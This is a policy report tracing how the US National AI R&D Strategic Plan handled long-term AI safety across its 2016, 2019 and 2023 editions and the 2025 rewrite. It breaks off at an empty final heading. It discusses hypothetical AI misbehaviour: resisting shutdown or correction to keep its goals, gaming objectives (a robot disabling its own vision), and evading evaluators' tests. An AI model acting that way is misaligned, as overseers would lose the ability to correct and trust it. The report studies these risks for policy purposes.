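# The US National AI R&D Strategic Plan and its strategy for long-term AI safety

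## What is the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, and what force does it have?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan is the US government's statement of which AI research federal money should support. The Obama administration published the first edition in October 2016. The first Trump administration updated it in June 2019, the Biden administration updated it again in May 2023, and the second Trump administration began rewriting it in April 2025. The plan covers all of AI research, from robotics to the supply of trained researchers, and groups its priorities under numbered strategies. Strategy 4, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", has the same number and heading in all three editions, and since 2016 it has covered both everyday reliability and long-term risks from more capable AI.

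A request for safety research in such a document matters only as far as the document influences the people who spend the money. Several federal bodies stand between the President and those people.

### OSTP, NSTC and NITRD

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the President on science and technology. OSTP also helps the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the President's annual budget request, review agencies' proposed research spending. OSTP's director manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across agencies. The NSTC works through committees and subcommittees of agency officials and regularly produces shared research strategies.

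The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates agencies' work in computing, networking and software. It dates from the High Performance Computing Act of 1991. According to NITRD, an NSTC subcommittee manages it under OSTP's authority. A National Coordination Office supplies staff, meeting rooms and technical help. Every year NITRD issues a supplement to the President's budget, in which agencies report their spending by subject.

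The agencies hold the research money. In the National Science and Technology Council's most recent *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), five bodies account for about four fifths of fiscal year 2024 spending in the AI category: the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of War (formerly Defense), its research agency DARPA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

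The White House orders the plan through OSTP and the NSTC, agency officials draft it with NITRD's staff, and the agencies fund research out of their own budgets. An agency's share of the writing team can differ greatly from its share of AI research funding. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists a writing team of 27, with one member from the NSF, none from DARPA, and ten from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a modest funder of AI research that works mainly on measurement and technical standards.

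### How the first plan came about

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence and a series of public workshops. *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by subcommittee co-chair Michael Garris, a NIST scientist, describes the subcommittee's charter, which ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017. The charter gave the subcommittee seven functions, including publishing a strategic plan for unclassified AI research in consultation with NITRD. The membership was broad and included the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration as well as the science agencies. OSTP and its partners held the workshops between May and July. The one in Pittsburgh on 28 June, held with Carnegie Mellon University, was on AI "technology, safety, and control".

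On 15 June the subcommittee directed the NITRD subcommittee to draft the plan, according to the finished document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). NITRD had no standing group for AI research at the time, so it formed a task force. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker, who ran the NSF's division for information and intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other members came from agencies including DARPA, the National Security Agency, NASA and the National Institutes of Health.

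The task force had to write a plan that set out clear research priorities, concentrated federal investment where industry was unlikely to invest, and addressed the supply of AI researchers. It drew on a survey of agency spending, the workshops, published research and an OSTP request for information on the future of AI, which received 161 responses by Garris's count. It drafted the plan from June to September, and the covering letter is dated 13 October 2016, four months after the order. A companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published at the same time, covered policy and regulation.

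A request for information (RFI) is a public notice in which a federal body asks for written comments from anyone interested. Each later revision of the plan has also begun with one. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence…* (2025), issued for the 2025 rewrite, is typical. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, on 29 April 2025 and gave the public until 29 May to reply. Anyone could submit one response, ideally two pages long and at most ten. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their words without attribution. The notice stated only that the comments would "inform" the new plan, so the drafters are free to ignore any of them.

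### Why the government should pay

The plan rests on an economic argument. The task force assumed in 2016 that industry would keep increasing its investment in AI, but that some important research would still receive too little funding because of "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily withhold from those who have not paid. Published scientific knowledge is a standard example.

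In the textbook version of the problem, a project costs *c* and would bring society benefits worth *B*, but the firm that pays for it can capture only a share *s* of them. The firm will go ahead only if *sB* > *c*, even though society gains whenever *B* > *c*. Projects for which *sB* < *c* < *B* are therefore worth doing, but no firm will do them. For example, if a project costs $10 million and brings $50 million of benefits, of which the firm can capture a tenth, the firm would spend $10 million to earn $5 million.

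The task force's second reason concerned time and risk. A firm may pass over long-term research because it often offers no near-term profit, even if the firm could keep most of the eventual gain. The 2016 plan therefore urged federal agencies to favour long-term research on AI itself and areas of social importance outside consumer markets, such as public health, criminal justice and national security.

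Later administrations kept the argument. The 2023 update refers to problems "that other sectors will not address on their own", and the 2025 notice contrasts industry's interest in immediate returns with research whose commercial payoff is uncertain. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of what industry will do. In 2016 the task force assumed that forecast was correct and did not estimate the shortfall in any particular field.

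If the public-goods argument holds for any part of Strategy 4, it should hold best for the long-term part. A company that sells an AI system has reason to make it reliable, since it would lose customers if the system failed. It has less reason to pay for safety methods that its competitors could copy, and even less to study the hazards of systems that nobody has built yet.

### The nine strategies

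The 2016 plan had seven strategies. Each update kept the existing ones and added one more.

| Strategy | 2016 plan (October 2016, Obama) | 2019 update (June 2019, Trump) | 2023 update (May 2023, Biden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make long-term investments in AI research | new | kept | kept |
| 2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | new | kept | kept |
| 3. Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | new | kept | kept |
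| 4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | new | kept | kept |
| 5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | new | kept | kept |
| 6. Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | new | kept | kept |
| 7. Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | new | kept | kept |
| 8. Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | – | new | kept |
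| 9. Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | – | – | new |

The headings have barely changed across three presidencies. In 2023, Strategy 1 became a call for "fundamental and responsible" research, and Strategy 6 began to refer to AI "systems" instead of "technologies". Administrations have revised the text beneath the headings much more freely, so the stable headings are consistent with an observation by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence…* (2025) says that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration".

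### What the plan can and cannot do

The plan does not fund research itself, because only Congress can appropriate money. Before a priority in the plan becomes a research grant, an agency draws up its budget proposal, the Office of Management and Budget reviews it with OSTP's help, the President sends a request to Congress, Congress decides the amounts, and the agency chooses which projects to fund. The plan can influence the first steps and the last, but in between its priorities compete with all other government spending.

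The plan also does not order agencies to do particular research. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, who co-chaired the NITRD subcommittee, wrote in the covering letter to the 2016 plan that it did not define research agendas for individual agencies. Agencies would continue to pursue priorities that fitted their missions, legal authorities and budgets, while coordinating so that the overall portfolio matched the plan. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, made the same point in his letter introducing the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), where he described the update as an "expectation for the overall portfolio".

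Each agency may decide that a subject as specific as long-term safety belongs to another agency's mission. If they all do, the whole portfolio can fall short of the plan even though no single agency has departed from it.

The plan also does not cover regulation. The 2016 edition sets no policy on the research or use of AI, and the 2019 update recommends no "policy or regulatory actions related to the governance or deployment of AI". The plan places no duties on companies that train powerful models, and Strategy 4 can only recommend research into how to make those models safe.

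Within these limits, the White House has tried to give the plan more influence over agencies. In 2016 the task force recommended that agencies develop a framework for carrying out the plan. By 2019 the NSTC had organised three groups to do this, the most senior being the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of the main research departments and agencies. In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed agencies to prioritise AI research in their annual budgeting. The 2019 update to the plan then set out which research the administration meant.

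### What the law requires

For its first four years the plan had no statute of its own, and a President could have let it lapse. That changed on 1 January 2021, when the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of the annual defence bill. When the White House launched an office to support the new initiative, it said that regular updates of the plan were now "codified into law".

Section 9413 in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) requires the director of OSTP, acting through the NSTC, to set up or designate an interagency committee. The White House gave this role to the Select Committee. The committee had to develop a strategic plan for AI within two years of the Act and must update it at least every three years. The plan must establish "goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating the agencies' work in seven areas, including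 long-term funding, data sets, computing facilities and training. Another of the areas is research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues".

The law therefore requires the plan to cover safety research, but the provision doesn't mention long-term safety. A future edition could drop all discussion of advanced AI and still comply, provided it kept some goals and measures for more ordinary safety research.

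The Act also links the plan loosely to funding. As part of the President's annual budget request, the committee must propose a coordinated budget intended to be sufficient for the initiative's goals and priorities. It must also report spending to Congress each year by department, but the Act does not require a breakdown by strategy. The Secretary of Commerce appoints an outside advisory committee, which must advise the President on several matters that bear on the plan, including whether the initiative adequately addresses safety.

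Section 9413 sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The two-year deadline fell on 1 January 2023, but the government did not publish the update until May. The three-year period for the next edition ended in May 2026. The requirement was still in the United States Code that the Government Publishing Office issued in August 2025, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the second Trump administration's general programme for AI, called for a new edition led by OSTP. Yet OSTP's news page on the White House website lists no new edition from late May to the end of October 2026.

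The initiative the Act created ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress extends it. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, states that the committee is considering legislation to reauthorise the Act. The only witness listed was Kratsios, by then director of OSTP.

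## What did the 2016 plan say about long-term AI safety?

The National Science and Technology Council gave Strategy 4 about three pages in the 2016 plan. Most of those pages cover reliability and security problems that engineers already faced. Long-term safety comes last, in a two-sentence paragraph of fewer than 100 words. The task force used that paragraph to raise the possibility that AI software might one day rewrite itself, and to ask for four kinds of research to keep such software safe.

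### The rest of Strategy 4

The task force started from the principle that people need assurance that an AI system is safe before they use it widely. It gave four reasons why that assurance is hard to get, citing a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems. Complex environments have too many possible states to test them all, so a system may meet conditions that its designers never considered. A system that keeps learning after release without supervision can develop emergent behaviour that is hard to predict. Human-machine interaction adds uncertainty because people respond to a system in different ways, and its safety may depend on how they respond. Goal misspecification, where the programmed goals differ from the intended ones, can occur because human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions.

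Goal misspecification is the problem most directly relevant to long-term safety. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control of advanced AI, sent OSTP a quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell explaining why a small gap between intended and programmed goals can do great harm. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the other *n* − *k* to extreme values when that improves its score. For example, if a delivery robot's score depends only on speed and fuel, its objective does not limit how much noise it makes. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the outcome may be very bad for them even though the score is excellent.

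The task force then named five areas for more investment. Explainability research would help users see why a system produced a given result. This is difficult with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Research on trust would produce systems that users could inspect, audit and take back control of. Verification and validation would confirm that a system meets its formal specification and its users' actual needs. Security research included adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks such as contaminating a model's training data or altering an object so that the model misidentifies it. The fifth area was long-term safety and value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people intend and value.

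The task force illustrated verification with a fault detector that NASA had used on the space shuttle, and security with a DARPA contest in which AI agents analysed and countered cyber attacks. It gave no example for long-term safety, and the plan's executive summary leaves the subject out of its description of Strategy 4. The slides of Garris, who sat on the task force, list the strategy's other four areas but also omit long-term safety. The slides include "general, scalable, human-like AI" among the research goals of Strategy 1.

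### What the long-term safety passage asked for

The passage is based on the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which the task force defined as substantial changes that software makes to itself without a human programmer. Such changes would undermine the assurance that the rest of Strategy 4 is meant to provide, because engineers test a particular version of a system and their results may no longer apply once the system rewrites itself. The task force wrote only that AI systems "may eventually" have this ability and gave no date or probability.

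The passage is also in tension with the section on verification, where the task force suggested that systems running alone for long periods might need to repair themselves. A system that repairs its own software is modifying itself. The definition relies on the word "substantial" to distinguish dangerous self-modification from the useful kind, but the task force did not say what counts as substantial.

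**Self-monitoring architectures** would check whether a system's behaviour stays consistent with its designers' original goals. One design puts a separate monitor beside the working system, and in Strategy 3 the task force described a two-tier version for ethical and legal checks. But a monitor needs a correct statement of the goals, and getting that statement wrong is the problem of goal misspecification. Software that can rewrite itself might also be able to rewrite its monitor. If engineers prevent the monitor from changing, it may become unable to interpret a system that has changed a great deal.

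**Confinement** means isolating a system while people evaluate it, and it is difficult because evaluators learn about a system only by exchanging information with it.

**Value learning** means having a system infer what users want from evidence such as their choices. Suppose the software in a travel assistant allows for two possible goals, saving money and saving time, and starts with a probability of 50% for each. The user then picks a slow, cheap train over a flight. A user who wanted to save money would make that choice with probability 0.9, and a user who wanted to save time would make it with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the user wants to save money:

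(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise the figure to about 95%.

The arithmetic is easy, but the 0.9 and the 0.2 have to come from a model of how people choose, and people often choose from habit or by mistake. If the user had not noticed the flight, the choice would be about equally likely under either goal, and the probability should have stayed near 50%. The calculation also cannot identify a goal that the programmers left out. The software would mistake a user who is afraid of flying for someone saving money, and each further train journey would raise the probability it assigned to that wrong answer.

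**Value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification** would keep a system's values in place however it rewrote the rest of itself. The task force asked for proof, which is a much higher standard than testing because it would have to cover every change the system could make, not just the changes tried so far. MIRI told OSTP that many of the techniques programmers use to verify software cannot be applied to modern machine learning systems. It also said that research was still needed on a formal account of how a system should reason about modifying itself.

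This request could make matters worse if the designers got the values wrong. The framework would then preserve the mistake, and the system might resist people who tried to correct it. The literal wording of the request avoids this problem because it covers only changes that the system makes to itself. In practice, though, resistance to those changes may be hard to separate from resistance to human correction. Russell argued that any sufficiently capable system will favour its own continued existence, because that helps it succeed in its task. By the same reasoning, it would favour keeping its current goals, whoever was trying to change them.

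One response is work on corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction, which aims to design objectives under which a system gains nothing by resisting correction. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed research on this, under the name "interruptibility", in a submission to OSTP that appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). MIRI's own submission called for objectives that let people shut a system down without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the shutdown.

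Both halves of that condition matter. Suppose a system's objective assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 4 to being shut down, so preventing shutdown is worth 6. If the designers add a bonus of 6 for shutdown, the two outcomes are equal and the incentive to prevent it disappears. If they add 8, the system gains by causing its own shutdown.

Even if the bonus is exact, a system that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to preserve the arrangement when it rewrites itself. The task force's request and the work on corrigibility therefore depend on each other, because acceptance of human correction would have to be something that self-modification cannot remove. The passage does not mention correction or shutdown.

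### Where the passage came from

The task force attached a footnote to Strategy 4's general call for investment in safety and security. It cites four papers as examples:

- "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues
- "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2016), by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark
- "Rise of Concerns about AI" (2015), by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz
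- "Responses to catastrophic AGI risk" (2014), a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, whom the footnote lists as "K. S.; R. Yampolsky"

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The footnote shows that the drafters knew of research on long-term risk. But it covers all five research areas, and the long-term passage has no citation of its own, so it is unclear from the footnote which paper, if any, led to which request. The survey is the closest match in subject to the long-term passage. "Concrete Problems" is about accidents with systems much like those of 2016, and none of its five problems involves software that rewrites itself.

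A second documented link is the Pittsburgh workshop, which included both people who would draft the plan and people whose work the plan cites. It took place thirteen days after the order to write the plan, and one day after a technical workshop at the same university. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes Amodei and Horvitz, who each co-wrote a paper in the footnote, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Task force co-chair Jason Matheny and task force member John Launchbury also spoke. The organisers had more immediate problems in mind, though. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) gave the example of an autonomous vehicle crossing a highway construction zone on a rainy night, and noted that safety becomes harder to ensure when systems adapt through machine learning.

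The responses to OSTP's request for information arrived while the task force was drafting. OSTP would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words. Several respondents asked for work on long-term safety:

- MIRI divided the field into specifying the right objectives, pursuing them reliably and tolerating design errors.
- Bostrom proposed four topics that he considered ready for funding: value learning, interruptibility, human oversight of systems that receive little feedback, and ways to stop systems from exploiting loopholes in their objectives.
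- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work on value alignment early, before serious problems occurred.
- Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked for more funding for several research agendas, including MIRI's and that of "Concrete Problems".

Other respondents were sceptical. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but he also called for funding a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms.

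The passage only partly overlaps with the responses. Value learning appears in both, and MIRI's proposal to re-check the safety properties of adaptive systems as they change resembles the passage's request for self-monitoring. But the passage omits shutdown, which both MIRI and Bostrom raised, and includes confinement, which appears in none of the responses that MIRI excerpted. This suggests, but does not establish, that the drafters already knew the older literature on general AI and did not simply adopt the safety groups' proposals. The plan does not identify who wrote which section, so there is no good basis for crediting the passage to Matheny, his co-chair Lynne Parker or any one respondent.

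### The companion report

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a policy report released alongside the plan, discusses general AI at much greater length and more sceptically. Its covering letter calls human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. The main text says general AI is at least decades away and describes this as the consensus of private-sector experts. A footnote adds that explosive growth in machine intelligence may not be possible.

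The report concludes that concern about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argues that near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. In either case, it recommends that the government deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The report also discusses expert surveys and forecasting tournaments as ways to track progress.

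The argument is strongest where present and future problems share a structure. In an example the report takes from "Concrete Problems", designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, and the robot covers the mess or disables its own vision. A more capable system could exploit a badly chosen objective in the same way, so research on the robot would help with both. The argument is weaker for work that has little use until systems become far more powerful, such as proving that a system's values will survive self-modification. MIRI's Andrew Critch told OSTP that a "try-it-and-see" approach would be unacceptable for superintelligent machines, and that researchers should begin developing the theory in advance.

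The two documents are still compatible. The companion report endorses long-term safety research in half a sentence, and the plan describes some of what that research would involve.

A week after the companion report was published, safety researchers at MIRI called it "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. This is not very surprising, since MIRI had advised OSTP against broad regulation and in favour of technical research. MIRI's post does not mention the plan, even though the plan's passage on long-term safety is closer to MIRI's research agenda than anything in the companion report.

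### Self-improvement in late 2026

Ten years later, there is direct evidence of how much AI contributes to its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

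The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

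Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works through the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must speed up by more than the overall pace, perhaps two- to threefold after allowing for uncertainty. Suppose the rate of algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*, so that it is proportional to √(*LC*). With *C* fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that productivity must rise roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

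Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes outside. Her comparison still involves human researchers, whereas the task force in 2016 imagined software that makes substantial changes to itself in place of human programmers. METR measured how quickly a company improves its models when human researchers have powerful AI assistance. Better models help produce still better ones, but people remain part of this feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that people will drop out of the process.

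The difference affects how the four requests apply. A value framework that resists self-modification would protect one program from its own edits. When a company uses one model to help build the next, the new model's values depend on how the company trains it, even if the old model's values are protected. Confinement and monitoring are easier to apply in this case, because the company can still test each new model before releasing it.

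## How did public comment and each revision change the safety strategy?

The plan's first revision kept the four research requests in the 2016 long-term safety passage unchanged, and the second removed them. One public comment from 2018 closely matches a change to Strategy 4, though not to the long-term passage. The influence of public comment on the later revisions is harder to trace.

### The 2019 update

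The first Trump administration ordered an update of the plan in August 2018. In NITRD's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), officials asked whether the plan needed revising and, if so, which aims to add, remove or modify. Respondents had from 26 September to 26 October to comment, according to NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018).

The National Science and Technology Council received nearly 50 responses from researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals, compared with 161 for the broader 2016 request for information. In his letter introducing the 2019 update, Kratsios wrote that nobody had called for removing any strategy.

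This is weaker support for long-term safety research than it may seem, because many respondents worked in research or represented researchers and had little reason to propose that the government fund fewer subjects. Some had other concerns. Fermilab, the national particle physics laboratory, answered from the perspective of high-energy physics in its *Response to NITRD, NCO, NSF Request for Information* (2019). The Council's summary of common themes covers fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, datasets, the workforce and partnerships with industry, but not long-term safety.

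The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society with over 3,000 members, discussed safety in some detail in its response, which appears in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). AAAI wanted methods to keep systems within safety limits as they continue to learn after release. It thought that formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, might help but would be limited for software that adapts and plans, so self-monitoring might be essential. The 2016 plan had also requested self-monitoring, but for software that rewrites itself, a less ordinary problem than the one AAAI raised. AAAI also repeated its earlier statement that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

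AAAI also identified speed and scale as the two main difficulties in controlling autonomous systems, because software can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. It gave high-speed trading as an example and suggested that the government consider limiting speed and scale in some settings. The 2019 update, which avoided recommending regulation, did not adopt this suggestion.

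The 2019 update does contain a recommendation very close to another of AAAI's points. AAAI had argued that AI safety engineers could learn from other branches of engineering, since losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems. The update also recommends borrowing from fields that have dealt with misbehaving autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, but it adds that problems specific to AI would require new techniques for testing and formal verification. The drafters seem to have accepted AAAI's advice but not its claim that the problems are the same.

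This advice appears in a box of new material above the 2016 text of Strategy 4. The box is mostly about attacks. The 2016 plan discussed altered inputs and contaminated training data, and the box adds model inversion, which extracts private information from a model.

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan acknowledged that technical solutions "remain elusive". It called on developers to consider safety at every stage of a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, and warned that the phrase "safety by design" might suggest that only designers were responsible for safety.

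The part of the box most relevant to long-term safety is a request for methods to create, evaluate, deploy and contain AI safely. These methods "must scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and evaluating them would require new metrics and benchmarks for "increasingly powerful systems".

Many safety checks scale poorly. Testing every combination of settings on a device with 20 on-off switches takes about a million tests, and with 40 switches it takes about a trillion. Human review has a different limit, because a reviewer may be unable to judge the work of a more skilled system.

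The update cites no source for the request, and its origin is unclear. The request does not appear to come from AAAI's response, because AAAI used "scale" to describe how widely a system's decisions reach and did not ask for safety methods that keep pace with more capable systems.

Below the box, the drafters reprinted the 2016 long-term safety passage word for word. They corrected the authors' names in the strategy's footnote, but it still cites the same four papers, none published after 2016. The box updates the discussion of attacks, while the long-term passage contains nothing about progress on its four requests in the intervening three years.

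### The 2023 update

The 2023 update drew on an interagency evaluation of the 2019 edition and on responses to another RFI. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the 2019 strategies were still broadly valid, but Strategy 4 was almost completely rewritten. The strategy's text does not link any of these changes to a public comment, so it is unclear how much respondents influenced them.

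The new Strategy 4 replaces the five research areas of 2016 with two headings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". It defines safety as mitigating the risk that a system produces new harm, and security as monitoring the system's integrity. Its fundamental question is how much testing is enough before releasing a system that does not always behave the same way or that nobody can fully explain.

Under "Building Safe AI", the drafters asked for safety methods that work on larger models, and for wider access to those models so that researchers outside the companies building them could study their problems. They also asked for ways to test combinations of AI and conventional software, because components that are safe separately may interact dangerously. "Securing AI" covers attacks on models and on the tools developers use to build them. Developers rely on only a few such tools, so an attacker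 who compromised one could affect many systems. The drafters also supported research on red teaming, in which trusted people act as attackers.

Long-term risk occupies the last paragraph of "Building Safe AI". The drafters named three kinds of risk:

- **Existential risk from artificial general intelligence.** An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The drafters wrote that general AI might develop "through self-modifying AI or other means".
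- **Entanglement.** AI may become so deeply embedded in daily life and other systems that it causes large-scale social or environmental problems that are currently difficult or impossible to predict.
- **Specification gaming.** A system may learn to meet its numerical targets without doing the task that people wanted.

This list is broader than the 2016 passage, which covered only software that modifies itself. The phrase "other means" could cover a company using one model to help build the next. The wording is also much more direct about how serious the danger might be.

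The paragraph on long-term risk is less specific about what researchers should do. It ends with the statement that the risks "are difficult to quantify currently and need additional research", but does not identify any particular research. The executive summary's description of Strategy 4 covers testing and cybersecurity but omits long-term risk, as the 2016 summary did.

| | 2016 plan | 2019 update | 2023 update |
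|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term danger | Software that makes substantial changes to itself | Same | Existential risk from general AI; entanglement of AI in daily life; specification gaming |
| Stated severity | None | None | Existential, or large-scale harm to society or the environment |
| Research requested in the long-term passage | Self-monitoring; confinement; value learning; value frameworks provably resistant to self-modification | Same four requests | "Additional research" |
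| Related requests elsewhere in Strategy 4 | New methods of verification and validation | Adds containment, and safety methods that scale with capability | Methods that scale with larger models; formal verification; metrics for goal alignment |
| Separate heading for long-term safety | Yes | Yes | No |

### Did the drafters only shorten the text?

The 2023 plan arguably just condensed the earlier material. Strategy 4 shrank from nearly four pages to about two, and its discussion of safety across a system's life refers to both previous editions. Some of the older ideas also survive in other paragraphs. The request for formal verification is related to the 2016 request for provable value frameworks, since both are requests for mathematical assurance. "Securing AI" includes "metrics for goal alignment" among the open issues, which keeps part of the work on value alignment in the strategy.

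This explains only some of the changes. Value learning and confinement have no clear counterpart in the new Strategy 4. Metrics for goal alignment could help measure the gap between a system's goals and the intended ones, but researchers would still need a way to close it.

The 2023 update also changed the meaning of some sentences it kept from 2019. The 2019 update calls for safe methods of creating, evaluating, deploying and containing AI. The 2023 update has almost the same list, but replaces "containment" with "monitoring". Containment keeps a system isolated, whereas monitoring lets it operate while people watch it. The 2019 update also warned that the phrase "safety by design" could mislead people, but the 2023 update uses it to name something that "must" be an important part of federal research. These changes may have been accidental, but they did not save space.

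The loss of detail made the plan less useful to the agencies that fund research. An official could have built a grant programme around the 2016 request for value learning. The 2023 paragraph could justify funding almost any research on long-term risk, but it offers little help in choosing between projects. It also gives no way to judge progress, even though the National AI Initiative Act already required the plan to include metrics.

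A broader request is defensible because the 2016 list depended heavily on one scenario. Proving that a system's values resist self-modification would not help with a model that meets its targets in unintended ways without changing its own software. But the drafters could have replaced the old list with a better one. For example, they could have asked how evaluators can detect specification gaming and whether training a system against one loophole teaches it to find others.

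### The rewrite that began in 2025

In 2018 officials asked whether the plan needed revising. By April 2025 the second Trump administration had already decided to replace the 2023 edition. The National Science Foundation asked in its notice how the previous administration's plan could be "rewritten" so that the United States could become the "unrivaled world leader" in AI.

The notice does not use the word "safety". Its closest examples are robustness in changing environments and research into "AI standards, security and reliability". But the examples were not exhaustive, and officials wanted to hear about research that industry was unlikely to fund. Long-term safety fits that criterion well, so respondents could bring it up and argue for it.

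NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) lists 333 responses, about seven times the number in 2018. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) wanted the administration to refocus the plan on making AI work for the American people. It recommended "unlocking AI" as the guiding goal, and research on how a system's technical design affects its performance. Such research could make AI more reliable, but ITIF started from AI's benefits, while the 2023 paragraph on long-term risk had started from possible harms. AAAI took a position between the two in its 2018 comments, asking for urgent work on safety while rejecting what it called "false perceptions of threat".

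Comments on the plan were probably not the main influence on its direction. Officials had already announced that they would align the plan with the AI Action Plan, the administration's wider programme, and would also consider comments submitted for that programme. NITRD counted 10,068 of those comments, about 30 times as many as it received on the research plan. The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, less than two months after comments on the research plan closed.

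In the Action Plan, the White House recommended that the next research plan prioritise "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness". The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's January 2026 hearing charter describes interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as ensuring that they remain under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries.

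The White House based this recommendation on national security. It wrote that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. Military and security agencies therefore struggle to use advanced AI where lives are at stake, and a better understanding of how models work would let them use it more fully. This section of the Action Plan does not mention existential risk or general AI.

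The recommendation is still more specific than the 2023 request for "additional research", and some of the resulting work could reduce long-term risk. Research on control could revive parts of the 2016 requests for self-monitoring and confinement. Interpretability could help researchers check whether a model is pursuing the goals its developers intended. These methods may be useful whether the sponsor is worried about a battlefield error or a loss of human control.

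The purpose could still affect which projects receive funding. A military user mainly needs a system to behave predictably in its assigned role. Long-term safety researchers also need to know how a more capable system might behave if it could recognise and evade their tests. An agency could fund much interpretability research without addressing that problem. The recommendation also has no direct equivalent to value learning, so it would not fully restore the 2016 list.

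### The delay in publishing a new plan

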